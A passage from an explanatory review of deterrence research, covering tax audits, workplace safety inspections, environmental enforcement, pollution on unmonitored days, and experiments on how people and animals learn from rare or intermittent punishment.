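The small fall after early postal audits would make sense if these audits revealed how little the IRS checks. A taxpayer's perceived risk of being caught, $\hat{p}$, is his estimate of the chance of an audit, $\hat{a}$, multiplied by his estimate of the chance that an audit would find what he is hiding, $\hat{d}$:

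$$\hat{p} = \hat{a} \times \hat{d}$$

Suppose a taxpayer with undeclared cash income puts the chance of an audit at 3 per cent and the chance that an audit would uncover the cash at 80 per cent, which gives a risk of 2.4 per cent. He then receives an audit letter about one deduction, with no mention of the cash. He raises his estimate of the chance of another audit to 5 per cent but lowers his estimate of the chance that it would uncover the cash to 30 per cent. His perceived risk falls to 1.5 per cent, even though he thinks another audit is more likely. Researchers who asked him only about the chance of an audit would record this as an increase in risk.

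This explanation doesn't fit late postal audits, which were equally impersonal but were followed by a large increase. Beer and colleagues conclude that neither the narrow focus of postal audits nor their impersonality fully explains the difference. They also ruled out differences in the tax issues that early and late audits examined, and they suspect a psychological cause. The falls were small, at 71 dollars in the first year and 127 in the second. Chance is unlikely to explain them, because results were similar for the tax years 2010 to 2013, but a flaw in the comparison group could produce the same pattern every year.

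Many people don't recognise a postal audit as an audit. In a survey of taxpayers whom the IRS had audited, most of those audited by post said they hadn't been audited, while most of those audited in person knew they had. About 40 per cent of people who receive postal audit notices don't reply to them or to the formal demand that follows. Such people may learn nothing about their audit risk.

### Is it higher perceived risk?

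Kleven and colleagues interpreted the Danish increase as evidence that people revise their beliefs about detection after an audit. Letters threatening an audit also raised reported income, and raised it more when they stated a higher probability. In a separate experiment, Doerrenberg, Pfrang and Schmitz told firms that their chance of an audit was 1, 10, 40 or 60 per cent, choosing the figure at random. A high figure produced 50 per cent more additional payroll tax than moral appeals did. These experiments show that a stated risk can change what people pay, but not how much an actual audit changes the risk they perceive.

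Learning the rules is a strong rival explanation for the Norwegian results. Fewer than one per cent of the audited taxpayers in Hebous and colleagues' sample paid a penalty. At a tax rate of 28 per cent, someone who claims a false deduction of 20,000 kroner saves 5,600 kroner if nobody checks. If the tax office checks but imposes no penalty, he pays only the 5,600 he already owed. A higher perceived audit risk therefore lowers the expected gain from a false claim, but without a penalty he can't end up worse off than if he had reported honestly. Deliberate cheats would have had little financial reason to stop, whereas people who had misunderstood the rules would have stopped once the tax office corrected them.

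The employment status of the people who made errors also suggests confusion. Only 14 per cent of the noncompliant taxpayers were self-employed, compared with 25 per cent of the compliant ones, although studies usually find more evasion among the self-employed. Hebous and colleagues conclude that learning the rules explains at least part of the effect. Fear could still explain some of it, because the law allowed penalties for deliberate evasion and a repeated false claim would look less like a mistake. According to Kasper and Rablen, another study, by Kotsadam and colleagues, attributes the increase in compliance after audits to better knowledge of tax law.

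Advani and colleagues, studying Britain, favour a third explanation, that an audit gives the tax office information which makes some later lies easier to detect. If auditors discover a pension of 6,000 pounds a year, the taxpayer can't easily leave it out three years later, because pensions seldom change. If they discover a sole trader earned 40,000 pounds, he can still report 25,000 three years later, because his business might really have shrunk.

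The researchers tested this by comparing how quickly the effect faded for different kinds of income. For pensions, about 80 per cent of the peak effect remained six years later, but for self-employment income and dividends, almost none remained after three years. They argue that a general rise in perceived audit risk would have faded equally fast for every kind of income, and that a change in the perceived penalty would have had a permanent effect. The American study also found that people with volatile incomes soon returned to their old behaviour.

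The estimates for individual income sources are imprecise, so Advani and colleagues also compared pairs of sources among people who had both. In eight of the ten possible pairs, the effect faded faster for the more volatile source. They treated the pairs like ten coin tosses and calculated a 5.5 per cent probability that at least eight would show this pattern by chance. But the pairs aren't independent, because they reuse the same five sources. If the effects for the five sources had faded in a random order, at least eight pairs would have shown the pattern about 12 per cent of the time.

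The test also assumes that a taxpayer has one estimate of the risk for all his income. But an audit may teach him that HMRC can trace pensions but struggles to verify cash takings, so he keeps a higher estimate for pensions. The researchers also treat the lack of response among compliant taxpayers as evidence against higher perceived risk, but honest taxpayers, like honest players in tax games, can't declare more than their full income.

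When an audit gives the tax office better information, it increases the taxpayer's real chance of being caught, but this can deter him only if he realises it. He is then responding to a new risk that the audit created, whereas a Bayesian learner uses the audit to improve his estimate of a risk that already existed. An authority needs to distinguish the two when predicting the effect of a cheap audit, because a brief visit might change someone's estimate of the audit rate but won't give the authority a reliable record of his income.

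One difference between the British and American audits makes it less likely that perceived audit risk changed much. HMRC didn't tell people that it had chosen them at random, so they could reasonably think that they were under suspicion and that auditors might return. The IRS did tell the people it audited, which should have removed most of that fear. Yet Advani and colleagues point out that the later increase was about one and a half times the direct revenue in both countries. Fear of being under suspicion therefore seems unnecessary for an effect of this size, although the two tax systems differ in many other ways.

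Lange suggests that a higher perceived audit probability sustained the increase among Norwegian firms. But the auditors also spent days going through each firm's accounting and salary systems, and even a letter listing the rules raised payments, so better knowledge of the rules could explain much of the increase. His main measures, payroll tax and the number of employees, do not measure what managers believed. Lange also describes an experiment by Bergolo and others in which letters about audits lowered the perceived probability of an audit but still reduced evasion.

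## How do firms behave after an inspection?

Workplace injuries usually fall after a safety inspection that ends in a penalty, though the size of the fall varies widely between studies. It is hard to say how much of this comes from higher perceived sanction risk, because inspectors also order repairs and make managers think about safety. The clearest evidence that firms learn about the regulator comes from firms that changed their conduct after it punished someone else.

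### What an inspection can change

Most of the workplace evidence concerns the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American agency that sets safety standards, inspects workplaces and fines employers. Suppose an OSHA inspector finds a press without a guard at a small metalworks, fines the owner and orders him to fit one. The owner may not have known the rule before. He has to fit the guard, because ignoring the order could bring a much larger penalty. He may decide that inspectors are more likely to come back than he had thought, and check his other machines. Or the visit may simply make safety a higher priority for him, in which case he might also teach his workers to lift heavy boxes properly, although no OSHA standard covers lifting.

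Mendeloff and Gray (2005), in *Inside the Black Box*, try to separate these responses by asking which injuries each of them should prevent.

| What the inspection changes | Injuries that should become rarer |
|---|---|
| The firm repairs the hazards that the inspector cited | Those caused by the cited hazards |
| The firm tries harder to comply with every standard | Those that any OSHA standard could prevent |
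| Managers pay more attention to safety | All kinds, including those that no standard covers |

Only the middle response could come directly from a higher estimate of inspection risk. Mendeloff and Gray point out that a reminder of the firm's legal and moral duties could also produce it.

### Injuries after an inspection

Gray and Scholz (1993), in *Does Regulatory Enforcement Work?*, followed 6,842 large manufacturing plants from 1979 to 1985. Injuries at a plant fell by 22 per cent in the few years after an inspection that imposed a penalty. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Do OSHA Inspections Reduce Injuries?*, inspections without a penalty appeared to have no effect.

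It is tempting to conclude that firms learn from fines and ignore mere visits. But penalties and serious violations overlapped by 95 to 99 per cent in these data, as Gray and Mendeloff (2002) note in *The Declining Effects of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries*. An inspection without a penalty was therefore nearly always one that found nothing serious to repair. In the early 1980s, many of these visits were hardly inspections at all. The inspector looked at the plant's injury records and left if its rate was below the manufacturing average. (This can't be the whole explanation, because inspections without penalties had no detectable effect in later years either.)

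The effect of penalty inspections has also shrunk. Using a simpler method than the 1993 paper, Gray and Mendeloff estimated that these inspections reduced injuries by 15 per cent in 1979–85, 8 per cent in 1987–91 and 1 per cent in 1992–98, the last of which is indistinguishable from zero. The 1993 method corrects for OSHA's tendency to inspect plants where safety is getting worse. Its estimates are higher, at 22, 15 and about 7 per cent, but they also fall over time.

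Part of the decline may have come about because employers increasingly gave injured workers lighter duties instead of time off. Inspections never seemed to reduce injuries handled this way. In an accounting sense, this shift explains over a third of the decline. Firms may also have come to know the inspection rate better, leaving them less to learn from each visit. If so, inspections should have had smaller effects in industries that OSHA visited often. But among workplaces with fewer than 250 workers, the effects in those industries were if anything slightly larger. Gray and Mendeloff found no clear explanation for the decline.

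As with tax audits, random selection gives firmer evidence that inspections reduce injuries. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that California's regulator had randomly selected for inspection with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) testified to Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower compensation costs. The researchers found no damage to the firms' sales, credit ratings, employment or survival.

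The same three researchers then studied a larger federal programme, which used a lottery to choose among workplaces with two to four times the national injury rate. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* summarises the results for 13,251 workplaces. In the year of the lottery and the three years after it, workplaces chosen for inspection had 3 per cent fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work. OSHA inspected only about 80 per cent of them, so being inspected reduced these injuries by an estimated 4 per cent. The result narrowly missed conventional statistical significance (p = 0.07).

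The published study, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), reports a larger effect of 9 per cent fewer serious injuries over five years. The figure of 4 per cent is probably too low, because OSHA also inspected 24 per cent of the losing workplaces within the next three years, so inspection rates in the two groups differed by only about 56 percentage points. Dividing the 3 per cent by 0.56 gives an effect of a little over 5 per cent. This correction is crude, but it shows that the late inspections explain only part of the gap. An effect between 4 and 9 per cent is a fair reading of the federal evidence.

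### Repair, attention or fear?

Studies of random inspections show that inspections prevent injuries, but not why. Mendeloff and Gray investigated this by comparing types of injury at manufacturing plants with fewer than 250 workers between 1992 and 1998, where inspections with penalties still seemed to work. Over four years, injuries from exertion, such as straining to lift something, fell by about 10 per cent. Injuries from getting caught in equipment, which many OSHA standards address, did not fall by a statistically reliable amount. There was some sign that fixing cited violations helped, since eye injuries fell by about a quarter after inspectors cited a plant under the general standard for protective equipment. But citations for missing machine guards had no visible effect on the injuries that guards prevent.

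The fall in strains is good but not decisive evidence that managers paid more attention to safety. A manager who fears another inspection may respond with general safety training, which prevents strains as well as violations. The study also counted only injuries that kept people off work, so a plant could reduce its recorded strains by giving injured workers desk jobs. Mendeloff and Gray found weak evidence that inspected plants did this more.

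OSHA's inspection schedule gives another reason to doubt that workplaces became safer because managers feared a second visit. For almost all of the period from 1979 to 1998, the agency chose sites for planned inspections at random within dangerous industries, but left out any workplace that had received a comprehensive inspection in the previous two years. A manager who knew this should have lowered his estimate of the risk after such an inspection. Yet in 1979–85, injuries fell about as much after planned inspections with penalties as after penalty inspections that followed a worker's complaint. Managers may not have known the rule, and a worker could still have called in an inspector at any time. Even so, workplaces became safer without a rise in the chance of another planned inspection.

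The size of the fine seems to matter little. Gray and Scholz (1991), in *Analyzing the Equity and Efficiency of OSHA Enforcement*, found that small penalties reduced injuries as much as larger ones, and that repeated inspections in the same year did not reduce injuries. The size of the speeding fine also mattered little in Říčany.

In *A Behavioral Approach to Compliance*, Scholz and Gray argue that firms do not behave as if they were calculating expected penalties. A firm that multiplies the chance of a penalty by its size should respond equally to a 10 per cent rise in either, but the plants they studied did not. They also cite the effect of a plant's own inspections as evidence that firms do not calculate this way. But this is evidence only about firms that already know the inspection rate, because a firm still learning the rate could respond to an inspection by revising its estimate of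 the expected penalty.

### What the next inspector finds

If firms comply out of fear and the fear fades, violations should increase with time since the last inspection. *The role of inspection sequence in compliance* (Ko, Mendeloff and Gray, 2010) examined this using 549,398 inspections of American manufacturing plants between 1972 and 2006. The number of violations fell by 28 to 48 per cent from a plant's first inspection to its second, and much more slowly after that. Violations rose with each year since the previous inspection, but only by about 15 per cent over five years.

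Suppose an inspector finds ten violations on the first visit. A second inspector would find six if he came soon afterwards, and about seven if he waited five more years. If the plants' compliance had depended on a belief that faded as fast as young men's did in Lochner's best model, the later visit would have found nearly ten. Physical repairs explain the slow rise in violations more easily, because a guard stays on a machine after everyone has forgotten the inspector. But managers' beliefs may last longer than young men's, and these data can't rule that out.

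The drop in violations between the first two inspections probably overstates the first one's effect. Earlier studies found that OSHA was more likely to return to workplaces where it had found many violations, so some of the drop is probably regression to the mean.

Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues (2021), in *The re-occurrence of violations in occupational safety and health administration inspections*, measured how often inspectors find the same standard violated again. They followed plants for ten years after serious violations of 91 common standards. For the median standard, inspectors found another violation in 4.0 per cent of later inspections. But many of those inspections covered only part of the workplace, or were done by a safety specialist when the standard concerned health. Among planned inspections of the right type, the median was 7.6 per cent.

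These rates rose in the first few years, mostly in health inspections, and then stayed fairly steady for the rest of the ten years. OSHA can charge a firm with a "repeat" violation, which carries a higher penalty, if it breaks the same standard within a fixed period, which was three years for most of the study. If the higher penalty had been the main reason for complying, violations should have increased once it no longer applied, but there was no clear jump. This again suggests that firms complied more because they had fixed the problem or formed a habit than because they feared the penalty.

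Citations reflect inspectors' behaviour as well as firms'. Mendeloff and colleagues found more repeat citations for standards that had brought higher initial penalties, the opposite of what deterrence predicts. They suggest that inspectors look harder for the violations they consider most dangerous. The general rule on machine guards had the highest repeat rate, cited again in 17.9 per cent of later inspections, but the second citation could concern a different machine, as when an employer fixes a saw and then buys an unguarded punch press.

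### Learning from another firm's punishment

An uninspected firm's response to another firm's fine is a better test of learning about the regulator, because the uninspected firm has received no repair order. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied fines for water pollution in the United States. The statewide violation rate fell by about two-thirds in the year after an additional fine. Other plants in the state responded almost as strongly as the fined plant.

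Shimshack and Ward attribute this to the regulator's reputation. The plants all deal with the same state agency, so a fine for one is good evidence of how the agency would treat the others. In the earlier formula for learning from a friend's arrest, the correlation $\rho$ between the two risks would be close to 1. Austrian households that evaded the television fee were in a similar position. But a state that starts issuing fines may also be getting tougher in other ways, which plants could notice without hearing about any particular fine. They would still be learning about the regulator, but the fine itself would explain less of the effect.

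If neighbours learn this much, studies that compare punished firms with unpunished ones can badly underestimate the effect of punishment. Suppose a fine cuts violations by 65 per cent at the plant that pays it and by 60 per cent at the other plants in the state. A researcher who used those other plants as a control group would find that the fine had almost no effect. The workplace lotteries could have the same weakness if managers at workplaces that weren't selected heard about the inspections and responded.

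But the general threat of a workplace inspection seems to have a weaker effect. The trade magazine ISHN summarises an evidence review that found strong evidence that actual citations and penalties reduce injuries, but evidence ranging from limited to mixed that the threat of them does. News of another firm's punishment may persuade firms more than knowing that OSHA exists, if they hear about it.

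Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, tested the effect of press releases that OSHA issued from 2009 about employers that had violated safety rules. Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'* explains that the policy applied to fines of at least $40,000, and that the releases went to local media and trade publications. An employer fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but only the first would be named in a press release. Johnson could therefore use the cutoff to measure how publicity affected other nearby workplaces in the same industry.

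Workplaces near one that OSHA had named in a press release complied substantially better and had fewer injuries. Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did. Part of the reason is presumably that few outsiders hear about an ordinary inspection, so it has little effect on neighbouring workplaces.

A press release about another firm's punishment could raise a manager's estimate of the chance that OSHA will inspect him. He also learns from it that a serious violation may be reported in the local paper, where his workers will read about it. Johnson's evidence suggests that employers improved mainly to avoid costly responses from workers. Managers may therefore have learned more about the consequences of being caught than about the likelihood, and they could have improved even if their perceived risk of being caught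 did not change.

### Penalties that grow with the record

A firm may also behave better after being caught because its next violation really will be punished more heavily. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) labels some polluting plants "high priority violators", which brings closer scrutiny and higher fines. In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) call this dynamic enforcement because a plant's treatment depends on its history.

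A simple example shows why fining repeat violations more heavily can work. An inspector visits a plant every year and always finds the same leak, which would cost $100,000 to repair. The plant has three years left to run. If the fine is a flat $30,000 a year, the owner doesn't repair the leak after the first fine, because he faces only $60,000 more. He pays $90,000 in all. If the first fine is $10,000 and each later one is $110,000, he repairs the leak after the first. The plant then pollutes for one year instead of three, and the owner pays a ninth as much in fines because the regulator never has to impose the larger ones.

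To estimate how much escalation matters, Blundell and colleagues modelled how plants decide when to invest in pollution control. They calculated that without escalation, pollution damage would rise by 164 per cent if total fines stayed the same. Fines would have to rise by 519 per cent to keep the damage constant. These figures come from simulating a policy the EPA has not tried, so they depend on how well the model captures plants' decisions, and their direction is more believable than their exact size.

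The owner in the example always knew that the inspector would find the leak, so his better behaviour after the fine doesn't show that he learned anything about the chance of being caught. This problem didn't arise in Říčany, where fines were fixed, but it does with OSHA, which raises penalties for repeat violations.

### Pollution on unmonitored days

Firms can respond very precisely to enforcement if they know when it will happen. The EPA uses air monitors, which state and local agencies help to run, to judge whether an area meets national air quality standards. Some measure the air every day. Others run on a predictable schedule, typically once every three, six or twelve days, according to an evaluation by the EPA Office of Inspector General (2025) of whether the EPA's oversight of monitoring had led to under-reported pollution.

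Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to show that areas with a monitor that ran every sixth day had significantly worse air on the days the monitor was off. The difference came from brief reductions in pollution on monitored days, especially when pollution was high and the city risked breaking the standard. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the reductions.

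The official record then makes the air look cleaner than it is. If a pollution index is 10 on each monitored day and 12 on the five days that follow, the recorded average is 10, while the actual average is about 11.7.

People can learn this pattern from the calendar, without being caught or escaping detection. The chance of a measurement is 100 per cent on one day and zero on the next five, and people who know the schedule can act on the true risk. A heavier penalty for bad readings would give a city more reason to clean the air on monitored days, but no direct reason to clean it on the others. A schedule that the city couldn't predict would give it a reason to clean the air every day.

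## Why do people discount penalties that are rarely imposed?

People who learn about a rare penalty from their own experience tend to act as if it were even rarer than it is. If the authorities catch one violation in twenty, most people who have committed ten have never been caught. Even people who have committed many violations seem to rely on only a few of them when deciding whether to commit another, and those few seldom include one that was caught.

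### Being told the odds, or learning them

A driver who reads that cameras catch 5 per cent of speeding trips can make what psychologists call a decision from description, while one who knows only what happened on his own trips has to make a decision from experience. For decades, studies of risky choice dealt almost entirely with description, and they found that people give small probabilities too much weight, a finding that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built into prospect theory in 1979. *Humans as intuitive classifiers* (Erev and Marx, 2023) reports that 83 per cent of Kahneman and Tversky's participants preferred a certain loss of 5 to a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000, although the average loss is the same. If offenders thought this way, rare but very harsh penalties would be a cheap way to deter them.

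The preference reverses when people have to discover the odds for themselves. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students in Haifa, Israel, choices between pairs of gambles. Half of the students read the outcomes and probabilities on a screen. The other half saw two unmarked buttons, and each press showed one outcome drawn at random from that button's gamble. They could press as often as they liked at no cost, then chose one button for a draw that paid real money.

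| Gamble | Alternative | Chose the gamble after reading the odds | Chose the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 for certain | 36% | 72% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |

The choice in the first row is the most like deciding whether to break a rule. The certain loss of 3 is like the cost of complying, and the gamble is like a violation with a 10 per cent risk of a heavy fine. The gamble loses slightly more on average, 3.2. Most students who read the odds chose the certain loss, while most who sampled took the gamble. In the last row the rare event is winning nothing, and sampling also made students act as if it hardly mattered. Across all six pairs in the experiment, the two groups' choices differed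 by an average of 36 percentage points, and only one of the six differences could plausibly be due to chance.

These results weaken Becker's argument that offenders must like risk if certainty deters them more than severity. The students in both groups came from the same university and presumably had similar tastes for risk, but they looked cautious or reckless depending on how they had learned the odds.

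### Why most records look too safe

If each violation carries an independent 5 per cent risk, the chance of escaping ten times in a row is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

So about 60 of every 100 people who violate ten times are never caught. The other 40 are caught at least 10 per cent of the time, which is at least twice the true rate. The average across all 100 is still 5 per cent, but no individual has that catch rate.

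| Violations per person | Never caught | Caught less than 5% of the time | Caught exactly 5% | Caught more than 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| 20 | 36% | 36% | 38% | 26% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 44% | 18% | 38% |

Sampling error can make a rare penalty seem less likely than it is, even to someone with a perfect memory. The error shrinks as a person's record of violations grows, but even after 100 violations, more records understate the risk than overstate it. The imbalance is probably greater among people still offending, because some of those who were caught unusually often will have quit.

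Sampling error was large in the Haifa experiment. The median student pressed the buttons 15 times in all, or about seven times per button, and 78 per cent of students saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. In the first gamble in the table, 12 of the 25 students saw the big loss less often than expected, and all 12 chose the gamble. Of the 13 who saw it as often as expected or more, six chose it.

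However, people whose experience makes the risk look too low may still overestimate it. The novice from the earlier examples starts with an estimate of 30 per cent, and under Bayes' rule ten escapes lower it only to 15 per cent, still three times the true rate. The students had no beliefs about the buttons before they pressed them, whereas most first-time offenders expect a high risk. Even the car thieves in Lochner's survey put their risk at about 45 per cent. If people discount rare penalties, it is strange that they overestimate the risk so much when interviewed.

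Erev and Marx describe the same contradiction in laboratory research. People who judge the probability of a rare event usually overestimate it, but people who choose from experience act as if they underestimated it. One reason for the overestimates is that a question about an event brings it to mind. In an experiment on why a car might not start, people's average estimate of the probability of a fuel system fault rose from 15 to 23 per cent when they saw a list of possible fuel problems. Careless answers also raise the average for a rare event, because a random answer between 0 and 100 is usually too high.

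A thief may therefore tell an interviewer that his chance of arrest is 45 per cent, but give arrest much less weight when he finds an unlocked car. This is a plausible explanation for part of the overestimation in surveys, though none of these experiments involved thieves.

### Using a few cases out of many

People may also neglect most of the evidence they have, which psychologists call reliance on small samples. If the true arrest rate for theft is 5 per cent, a man who has been arrested for five of his 100 thefts has a record that matches it exactly. But if he thinks of only five of those thefts at random before the next one, there is a 77 per cent chance that none of them ended in arrest. He will usually act as if arrest never happened, although he could list all five arrests if asked.

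To separate this habit from sampling error, experimenters must make what people see match the true odds. If people then give the rare event its proper weight, sampling error was the whole problem. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that it largely was. Barron and Ursino (2013) argue instead, in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, that the underweighting goes beyond sampling error. The Haifa data can't settle the question, but they may point to a second cause. Students made about seven draws, so anyone who saw the big loss even once had seen it more often than its 10 per cent probability implied. Six of the 13 students who saw it still took the gamble.

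Experience influences people's choices even when they have been told the odds. In another experiment that Erev and Marx report, participants chose 25 times between a sure payoff of 2 and a gamble that paid 101 with a probability of 1 per cent and 1 otherwise. Both options are worth 2 on average, and participants read the odds at the start. In the first five rounds, before they saw any outcomes, they chose the gamble 55 per cent of the time. Once they began to see outcomes, the share fell to 41 per cent. This isn't a clean test of reliance on small samples, because about four in five participants would never have seen the 101 come up. But they had been told its probability, so they weren't simply unaware of it.

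Making a rare loss larger doesn't necessarily make people notice it either. In *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, participants still chose a gamble with a rare loss of 40 in 79 per cent of the later rounds. When the rare outcome was instead losing nothing, participants chose the gamble only 7 per cent of the time.

It is less clear which few cases people use. Hertwig and colleagues found that the second half of each student's draws predicted 75 per cent of the final choices, compared with 59 per cent for the first half, which suggests that people favour recent outcomes. But according to Erev and Marx, models in which people consult a small sample of past experiences won four competitions to predict choices in new experiments. If people rely mainly on recent cases, being caught should deter them strongly at first, then less with each escape. If they draw cases at random from a long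 history, a catch last year is as likely to come to mind as one last week.

### Small fines often, or large fines rarely

Suppose a man gains 10 from every violation. Before each decision, he recalls four of his earlier violations at random, and he violates again if he gained more from those four than he paid in fines. The fines below all average 12 per violation, so he loses an average of 2 each time he violates.

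| Catch rate | Fine | Chance that he violates again |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 240 | 81% |
| 10% | 120 | 66% |
| 25% | 48 | 32% |
| 50% | 24 | 31% |

In this example, the largest fine deters him least because he seldom remembers paying it. More frequent enforcement deters him much more at first, but makes almost no difference once the catch rate exceeds about 25 per cent.

Teodorescu, Plonsky, Ayal and Barkan (2021) found much the same pattern in four experiments with 816 students and online participants. According to the American Technion Society's *On Violations, Enforcement, and Deterrence* (2021), participants had many opportunities to earn more money by reporting a false result. At first nobody checked. The experimenters then announced random checks, which were frequent with small fines for one group and rare with large fines for the other. The expected cost of a violation was the same in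 both groups.

Frequent small fines reduced violations more than rare large ones. The advantage was greatest among participants who had cheated most when nobody was checking, and it remained when the experimenters announced the size of the fine in advance but not how often they would check. The advantage grew when checks were rarer and disappeared when the inspection rate was moderate, as in the last two rows of the table. A simple taste for risk doesn't explain this pattern as easily. According to the American Technion Society, when enforcement catches less than 10 per cent of violations, raising that share by a few percentage points can reduce violations drastically.

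The researchers therefore recommend spending on more frequent enforcement rather than harsher punishment. But policies with the same expected fine don't all cost the authorities the same amount. Raising the catch rate from 5 to 25 per cent might take five times as many inspectors, while a higher fine needs only a change in the rules. The experiments show which policy deters more at a given expected fine, but an agency also needs to know how much more that policy would cost.

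Similar experiments on learning from punishment also found that people respond less to rare penalties. *A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity* compared a 40 per cent chance of losing 10 per cent of one's points with a 10 per cent chance of losing 40 per cent, and the two groups behaved differently although the expected loss was the same. A 2025 study, *Causal inference and cognitive-behavioral integration deficits drive stable variation in human punishment*, found that mild, frequent punishment led to more avoidance than severe, infrequent punishment, though the difference was modest and accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation between people. Participants in these tasks also had to work out which of their actions led to punishment, which is harder when punishment is rare. This problem should matter less for drivers, because a speeding ticket states the offence.

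Evidence from actual workplaces supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. *Regulation enforcement*, which uses mining data from 2004 to 2009, found that mines didn't become safer when penalties rose but inspection rates stayed the same. Accidents fell significantly when inspections also increased. Penalties were already higher by then, so the comparison doesn't show whether more inspections would have worked with the old penalties.

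Erev, Ingram and colleagues (2010), in *Continuous punishment and the potential of gentle rule enforcement*, applied the idea to university exams. Proctors had been drawing maps of where students sat, which could help to prove cheating later and justify a harsh punishment. The researchers asked them to delay the maps and instead move any student who seemed to be looking around to the front row. The student lost about a minute, and Erev and Marx report that cheating fell. Some of the drop may not have come from learning, because a proctor who isn't drawing a map can watch the room, and a student in the front row has fewer papers to copy from. In the 2010 paper's simulations, the success of gentle, continuous punishment depended on the probability of detection and the enforcer's resources, so a mild penalty would have little value if it were rarely imposed.

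Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) tested whether people take a heavy fine as a sign of serious enforcement. In their experiment, some participants enforced a rule and others could break it. Enforcers who deliberately chose higher sanctions also chose higher detection probabilities, so a high sanction indicated a higher risk of being caught. But potential offenders' average estimate of that risk was practically the same whatever the sanction.

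### Just after a catch

People are least careful soon after a rare loss and most careful a good while later. In the experiments that Erev and Marx summarise, participants chose 100 times between a certain zero and a gamble with a rare, extreme outcome, and saw after every round what both options had paid. The tendency to choose the option that the rare outcome favoured was lowest three rounds afterwards and highest 11 to 16 rounds afterwards. This dip and later rise is called the wavy recency effect. If people favoured their most recent experiences, they would be most cautious immediately after a rare loss. Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev (2015), in *Reliance on small samples, the wavy recency effect, and similarity-based learning*, proposed instead that people respond to sequences of outcomes.

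The proposed explanation is that people look for past situations that resemble the present one. Suppose a gamble loses 10 one time in ten and otherwise wins 1. By round 64, a player who hasn't lost in the last three rounds can look back on about 44 similar situations, but one who lost in the previous round has only about five. There is a 60 per cent chance that the gamble came out ahead over those five, compared with just under 50 per cent over the 44. A recent loss therefore makes the player more willing to gamble, even if he doesn't misjudge the odds of two losses in a row.

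This is an attractive alternative to the gambler's fallacy for explaining why compliance drops after audits in tax games. It only partly fits the timing, because compliance in those games falls in the very next round. It also can't explain how people respond to a first audit or a first arrest, because they have no earlier experience of having just been caught.

The effect also depends on what people see when they behave well. *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect* (Plonsky and Erev, 2017) found the wave after rare losses only when participants also saw the outcome of the option they had turned down. A player in a tax game normally learns whether the computer audited him even if he declared everything. But a thief who stays at home doesn't learn whether the police would have caught him, so for most crimes the research on wavy recency gives little reason to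 expect a dip in caution after an arrest. This agrees with the panel evidence, in which perceived risk was highest soon after an arrest.

Researchers also disagree about how common the wave is. Plonsky and Teodorescu claimed to see it in data that Yechiam and two colleagues had published, but Yechiam, Ashby and Konstantinidis (2020) replied in *Choice rates are independent from perceived patterns (when patterns are not obvious)* that the wave in their data wasn't statistically significant. They found that people tended to favour whatever had recently done well. *On the nature of recency after rare event in decisions from experience*, which pools 3 million choices by 8,000 participants in 139 studies, notes that earlier work had found both repetition and avoidance after a rare win. In a 2025 conference talk, *Negative Recency in Experience-Based Risky Choice and the Description-Experience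 Gap*, Schlegelmilch, Wills and von Helversen still treated negative or wavy recency as an observed effect that needs explaining.

Even where the wave exists, its length in rounds is hard to translate into real time. Fifteen rounds take a few minutes in a laboratory, but they would take three weeks for a commuter who speeds every working day and 15 years for someone who files one tax return a year. By then, the taxpayer would probably have forgotten what followed his last audit.

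## How do intermittent and delayed punishments affect behaviour?

Punishment usually reduces a behaviour less when it is delayed or follows only some instances of the behaviour. Most of the evidence comes from hungry rats and pigeons that received electric shocks within seconds of pressing a lever or pecking a key. This evidence is therefore more useful for showing how learning from punishment can fail than for predicting how an arrest will affect behaviour.

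Behavioural researchers use "punishment" as a technical term, but their definitions vary. *The Varied Effects of Punishment on Behavior* (Church, 1963) defines it as a procedure in which something unpleasant depends on a response. In an influential 1966 review, Nathan Azrin and William Holz counted a consequence as punishment only if it makes the behaviour it follows less likely. On their definition, a fine that doesn't change a driver's speed isn't punishment.

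Neither definition involves belief. These researchers count lever presses, whereas criminologists ask people to estimate their chance of being caught as a percentage. A person's behaviour can change even when that estimate doesn't.

### Punishing every nth response

Azrin, Holz and Hake (1963), in *Fixed-ratio punishment*, let pigeons earn food by pecking a key. Food became available at irregular intervals, and the next peck delivered it. The researchers then added a shock after every nth peck while the food continued. If n is 20, the catch rate is 5 per cent. These intermittent shocks reduced pecking more slowly and less completely than a shock after every peck.

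Because the shocks followed a fixed count, the peck just after a shock was always safe. A bird that had learned this might have pecked fastest at that point, like an offender who relaxes after an arrest because he thinks another is unlikely. At first the birds did the opposite, pecking slowly after each shock and then speeding up until the next one. They later settled into a steady but reduced rate. (In some other experiments, animals responded faster after a shock, apparently because it had come to signal a safe period.)

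Intermittent punishment can still work well if the animal has an alternative. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Disinhibition of ventral tegmental area during initial punishment learning*, trained rats to press two levers for food, then shocked them after every tenth press on one of the levers. The rats pressed that lever much less but kept pressing the other, which earned food without shocks. Azrin and Holz had also stressed that punishment is more effective when the animal can get the same reward in another way. Without an alternative, as when a pigeon has only one key, the animal has to risk a shock or go without food.

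### Why delay weakens punishment

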